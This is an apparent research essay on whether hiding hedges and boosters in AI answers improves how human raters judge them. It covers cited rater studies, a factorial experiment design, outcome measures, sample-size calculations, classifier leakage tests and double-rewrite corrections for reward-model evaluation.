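Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, tested something close to the reverse of masking. They used recordings of people solving puzzles with GPT-4.1, in which the person could see the target pattern and described each piece, and the model picked a piece and reported what it had done. Another 210 people read the recordings from the human partner's position, rated how confident the model sounded and how likely it was to have picked the right piece, and said whether they would accept the move.

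The researchers kept the moves the same and changed the messages. One group read the originals, and another read messages that precisely described the chosen piece. Two more groups read those descriptions with hedges added to some of them. For one group, the researchers used the correct answers to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. For the other, they added hedges wherever the model's own stated beliefs showed high uncertainty.

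| Message | How confident it sounded (0–100) | Wrong moves accepted | Right moves accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 85.5 | 78.3% | 79.0% |
| With description | 85.7 | 57.1% | 78.6% |
| With description and well-placed hedges | 58.5 | 36.4% | 73.7% |
| With description and hedges from the model's uncertainty | 56.6 | 50.2% | 60.1% |

Deleting the hedges from either of the last two versions would leave the plain description and make the model sound nearly 30 points more confident, but the effect on people's judgment would differ. People accepted 57% of wrong moves without hedges and 36% with well-placed hedges, a difference that was only just significant (p = .049). They accepted slightly more wrong moves without hedges than with badly placed ones, but many more right moves. The gap between the acceptance rates for right and wrong moves was 21.5 points without hedges and 10 points with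 badly placed ones, although that difference could be due to chance.

The descriptions had the opposite pattern. They did not change how confident the model sounded, yet they cut acceptance of wrong moves by 21 points, presumably because people could compare the description with the instruction. A mask that removed such detail would make raters worse at the task, and a test of perceived confidence would not reveal it. (The original messages already scored 85.5 for confidence, so there was not much room for added detail to raise the score.)

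Poelitz and colleagues added hedges rather than deleting them, used no boosters, and asked people what they would do instead of observing what they did. Still, *I'm Not Sure, But…* (2024) reports a similar result. When an AI system's answers included first-person doubt, participants agreed with the system less often and were more accurate, apparently because they relied less on its wrong answers. Impersonal phrases such as "It's not clear, but…" had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. Deleting some hedges could therefore matter more than deleting others.

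*Critical or Compliant?* shows why a test should measure error detection as well as approval. Each of 800 participants read one explanation of a moral judgment and said whether it contained an error. They found 50.4% of the errors when the wording was hedged, 47.0% when it was neutral and 40.5% when it was confident. Their agreement with the verdict and trust in the system hardly varied with tone, so a study that measured only those would have missed the effect. However, 15.5% of the people who read an explanation with no error reported one anyway. Hedged wording might make readers better at spotting errors or just more suspicious, and distinguishing the two requires the false-alarm rate for each tone.

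Two other studies hid something different. *Hide or Highlight* (2025) compares the effects on trust of an unaltered answer and four ways of presenting its less reliable content, such as highlighting it. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) gave raters an AI assistant to help them check sentences written by Google's Gemini. Raters relied on the assistant too much when they could see its verdict, confidence and explanation. Showing them only its search results and quoted evidence worked better on the sentences the assistant was least sure about. Hiding a confident verdict can evidently help if raters still have evidence to check.

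As the raters gained practice, however, even the evidence stopped helping them, and the more leading kinds of assistance became harmful. A mask that works on new raters may likewise need retesting once those raters have more practice.

### A factorial experiment

A direct test would vary each confidence signal separately. Style instructions cannot do this, because the cautious instruction used by Hosking and colleagues changed length and the number of claims as well as tone. A factorial experiment uses every combination of the chosen features, so researchers can estimate the effect of each while the others are balanced.

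| Feature | One version | Other version |
|---|---|---|
| Marker | "definitely" | "probably" |
| Precision | "in 1847" | "in the 1840s" |
| Detail | Names the engineer | Does not |
| Length | 15 words | 40 words |

These four features give 16 versions of each answer. To separate detail from length, the versions without the engineer's name need padding with the same number of words. The masked group sees the same answers after the interface has deleted the markers. If the deletion leaves no trace of them, the "definitely" and "probably" versions become identical and only eight texts remain.

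Correctness has to stay fixed while the other features change. This is difficult when varying precision, because "the 1840s" can be right when "1847" is wrong. The researchers should therefore choose wrong answers that miss by more than a decade. For example, both answers are wrong for a bridge that opened in 1862 and right for one that opened in 1847. The engineer's name should be correct in every answer, and raters should judge only the opening date.

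The rest of the text must not reveal the date either. *Fairness or Fluency?* prompts a model to write two responses that differ only in the essence of the answer, then to check whether the surrounding words reveal which answer each response contains. A reference to "the railway boom of the 1840s" would fail that check.

Different raters should see the masked and unmasked versions, because markers can affect how people read the text around them. In the puzzle study, wrong moves without a hedge scored 85.0 for confidence in the group that never saw a hedge, but 69.9 in the group that saw well-placed hedges on other moves. Raters should also see only one version of each question. *IdeaTaste* (2026), which compares research ideas, similarly places an AI proposal and the published paper it overlaps with in different blocks so that no reviewer sees both.

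This design can also show whether raters rely more on other signals once the markers are removed. Suppose an exact year raises approval by 5 points among raters who see the markers and by 10 points among those who do not. Masking would then have doubled the year's effect on approval.

### Four outcomes

Raters should say how sure each answer sounds, how likely it is to be right, and whether they approve it. Researchers can calculate four outcomes from the last two:

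- Approval of wrong answers, which masking should lower.
- Approval of right answers, which it should not lower much.
- Discrimination. The simplest measure is the approval rate for right answers minus the rate for wrong ones.
- Calibration of the raters' estimates.

Measuring how often raters approve wrong answers is not enough to test whether masking worked. In a hypothetical example, two groups of raters each judge 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones.

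| | Original answers | Masked answers |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers approved | 80 | 70 |
| Wrong answers approved | 50 | 40 |
| Discrimination | 30 points | 30 points |
| Correct verdicts out of 200 | 130 | 130 |

With the mask, raters approved ten fewer wrong answers but also ten fewer right ones, so they became stricter but no more accurate. Reporting only the fall from 50 to 40 could make the masking look successful.

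The share of correct verdicts can also mislead, because it depends on how many answers are right. With the same approval rates, it would fall from 71% to 67% if 70% of the answers were right, but rise from 59% to 63% if only 30% were. Calibration might also improve without the raters getting any better at picking out errors. For example, if half of the answers were right and the raters' average estimate fell from 65% to 55%, the estimate would be closer to the truth.

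When raters choose between a right answer and a wrong one, being equally strict towards both doesn't affect their choice. The outcome to measure is then how often they choose the right answer.

Discrimination may stay the same after masking because tone was not causing the errors. In *RealMath-Eval*, for example, putting student solutions into a standard format barely improved a model's grading.

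### How many judgments are enough?

To compare two approval rates, p₁ and p₂, the number of independent judgments needed in each group is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from a two-sided test at the 5% level, and the 0.84 from 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size. To detect a fall in approval of wrong answers from 50% to 45%, each group needs about 1,560 judgments of wrong answers.

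Judgments by the same person are not fully independent, since some raters approve nearly everything. If each rater judges 20 answers and judgments by the same rater have a correlation of 0.05, the required sample nearly doubles, to about 3,040 judgments per group.

An improvement in discrimination is harder to detect because it involves four approval rates instead of two. Suppose masking lowers approval of wrong answers from 50% to 45% and leaves approval of right answers at 80%. Detecting that change would take about 2,560 independent judgments of right answers and 2,560 of wrong ones in each group, or more than 10,000 in all. The puzzle study had about 42 people in each condition, so it could reliably detect only large effects.

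A test of the mask should use answers that contain markers, because using ordinary answers would make it much less sensitive. If 2.1% of wrong answers contain boosters, as in *Wrong with Confidence*, and deleting the boosters lowers approval of those answers by 20 points, approval of all wrong answers falls by only 0.42 points. Detecting that drop from a starting approval of 50% would take over 220,000 judgments per group. Researchers can estimate separately how common answers with markers are.

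### Can a classifier recover the deleted words?

A leakage test checks whether masked text still reveals what the mask removed. *Adversarial Removal of Demographic Attributes from Text Data* (Elazar and Goldberg, 2018) defines an attribute as leaked if a classifier can predict it more accurately than chance. Elazar and Goldberg trained one neural network to identify the sentiment of tweets and a second, the adversary, to predict the writer's race from the first network's internal representation of each tweet. The first network also learned to produce representations from which the adversary could not predict race. The race labels were themselves predicted from the writer's location and word choice.

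The training appeared to succeed, since the adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. But a new classifier trained on the finished representations reached 56.0%, and 59.7% on tweets not used in the original training. Without any attempt at removal, the figure was 64.5%. The training had removed some of the information about race, but less than the adversary's score suggested. A developer who uses a classifier to build a mask should therefore train a new one to test it.

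The method Elazar and Goldberg used on internal representations also applies to edited text. A developer would mask equal numbers of boosted and hedged answers, train a classifier on some of them to predict which marker each had contained, and test it on the rest. In the longer bridge answer, "It carried 12,400 passengers in its first week, although no ticket records survive", the final clause might help the classifier predict that the original contained "probably".

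The test answers should be balanced in other ways too. If models hedge mostly about obscure bridges, the classifier may learn which bridges are obscure instead of detecting the remaining signs of confidence. Elazar and Goldberg avoided a similar problem by training and testing the fresh classifier on data in which race and sentiment were unrelated.

A classifier's success does not show that the leftover clues influence people. It learns from thousands of labelled examples and can use clues that no reader would notice. If the mask leaves a double space wherever it deletes "definitely", a classifier could identify every such answer even if the extra space has no effect on raters' judgments. Readers may also notice a clue without taking it as a sign of confidence.

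Even if a classifier can't tell boosted answers from hedged ones after masking, the answers may not sound neutral. For example, if both kinds contain exact years, the years won't help the classifier tell them apart, but readers may still find all the answers confident.

People can also take a leakage test. *IdeaTaste* asks reviewers whether each document is a real paper or an AI proposal, with "cannot tell" as a third option, and uses equal numbers of both so that reviewers can't do well by favouring the more common type. Raters could similarly guess whether a masked answer had contained a booster or a hedge. Even if they guessed well, one would still need to check their ratings to see whether the remaining cues affected their judgment.

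### Correcting for imperfect rewrites

A model that rewrites an answer to change one feature usually changes others. If it removes the boosters and also fixes the spelling, a difference in ratings could come from either edit. Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, deal with this by rewriting twice. Applied to boosters, their method has three steps:

1. A model rewrites the original answer without boosters.
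2. The model rewrites that version to put boosters back.
3. The researchers compare the scores of the two rewrites and ignore the score of the original.

Both rewrites have been through the model, so both should have the corrected spelling. The estimated effect of boosters is the average of

score(boosters put back) − score(boosters removed)

Reber and colleagues tested the method on a feature that should not affect the score, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typos only to reviews that started with one. A reward model gave one such review −7.6. When GPT-4o rewrote it to start with a consonant, it also fixed the typos, and the score rose to −5.6. Comparing those two scores would suggest that starting with a vowel lowers the score by 2 points. But when GPT-4o rewrote the new version to start with a vowel again, the score stayed at −5.6, so the estimated effect was zero.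 Across the whole set, the double-rewrite estimate stayed near zero however many typos the researchers added, while the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero as typos increased.

For several leading reward models, simply comparing long answers with short ones gave a much higher estimate of the preference for length than the double rewrites did.

The proof that the method works assumes that the unwanted changes don't depend on the direction of the rewrite, and that their effect on the score simply adds to the effect of the feature being tested. Spelling corrections probably meet the first condition, but changes to other confidence signals may not. A model asked to make an answer sound surer might change "the 1840s" to "1847", then leave the year alone when asked to make the answer sound less sure. The exact year would then appear in only one of the two versions, and its effect would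 not cancel out.

Bharadwaj and colleagues used double rewrites for the pairs they showed to human raters, so the method is practical for tests with people. But the longer answer in their exercise example still gained a precise figure, so someone has to check the pairs for such changes. The method also corrects only the estimate of an effect, not the text that raters see in a masking interface.
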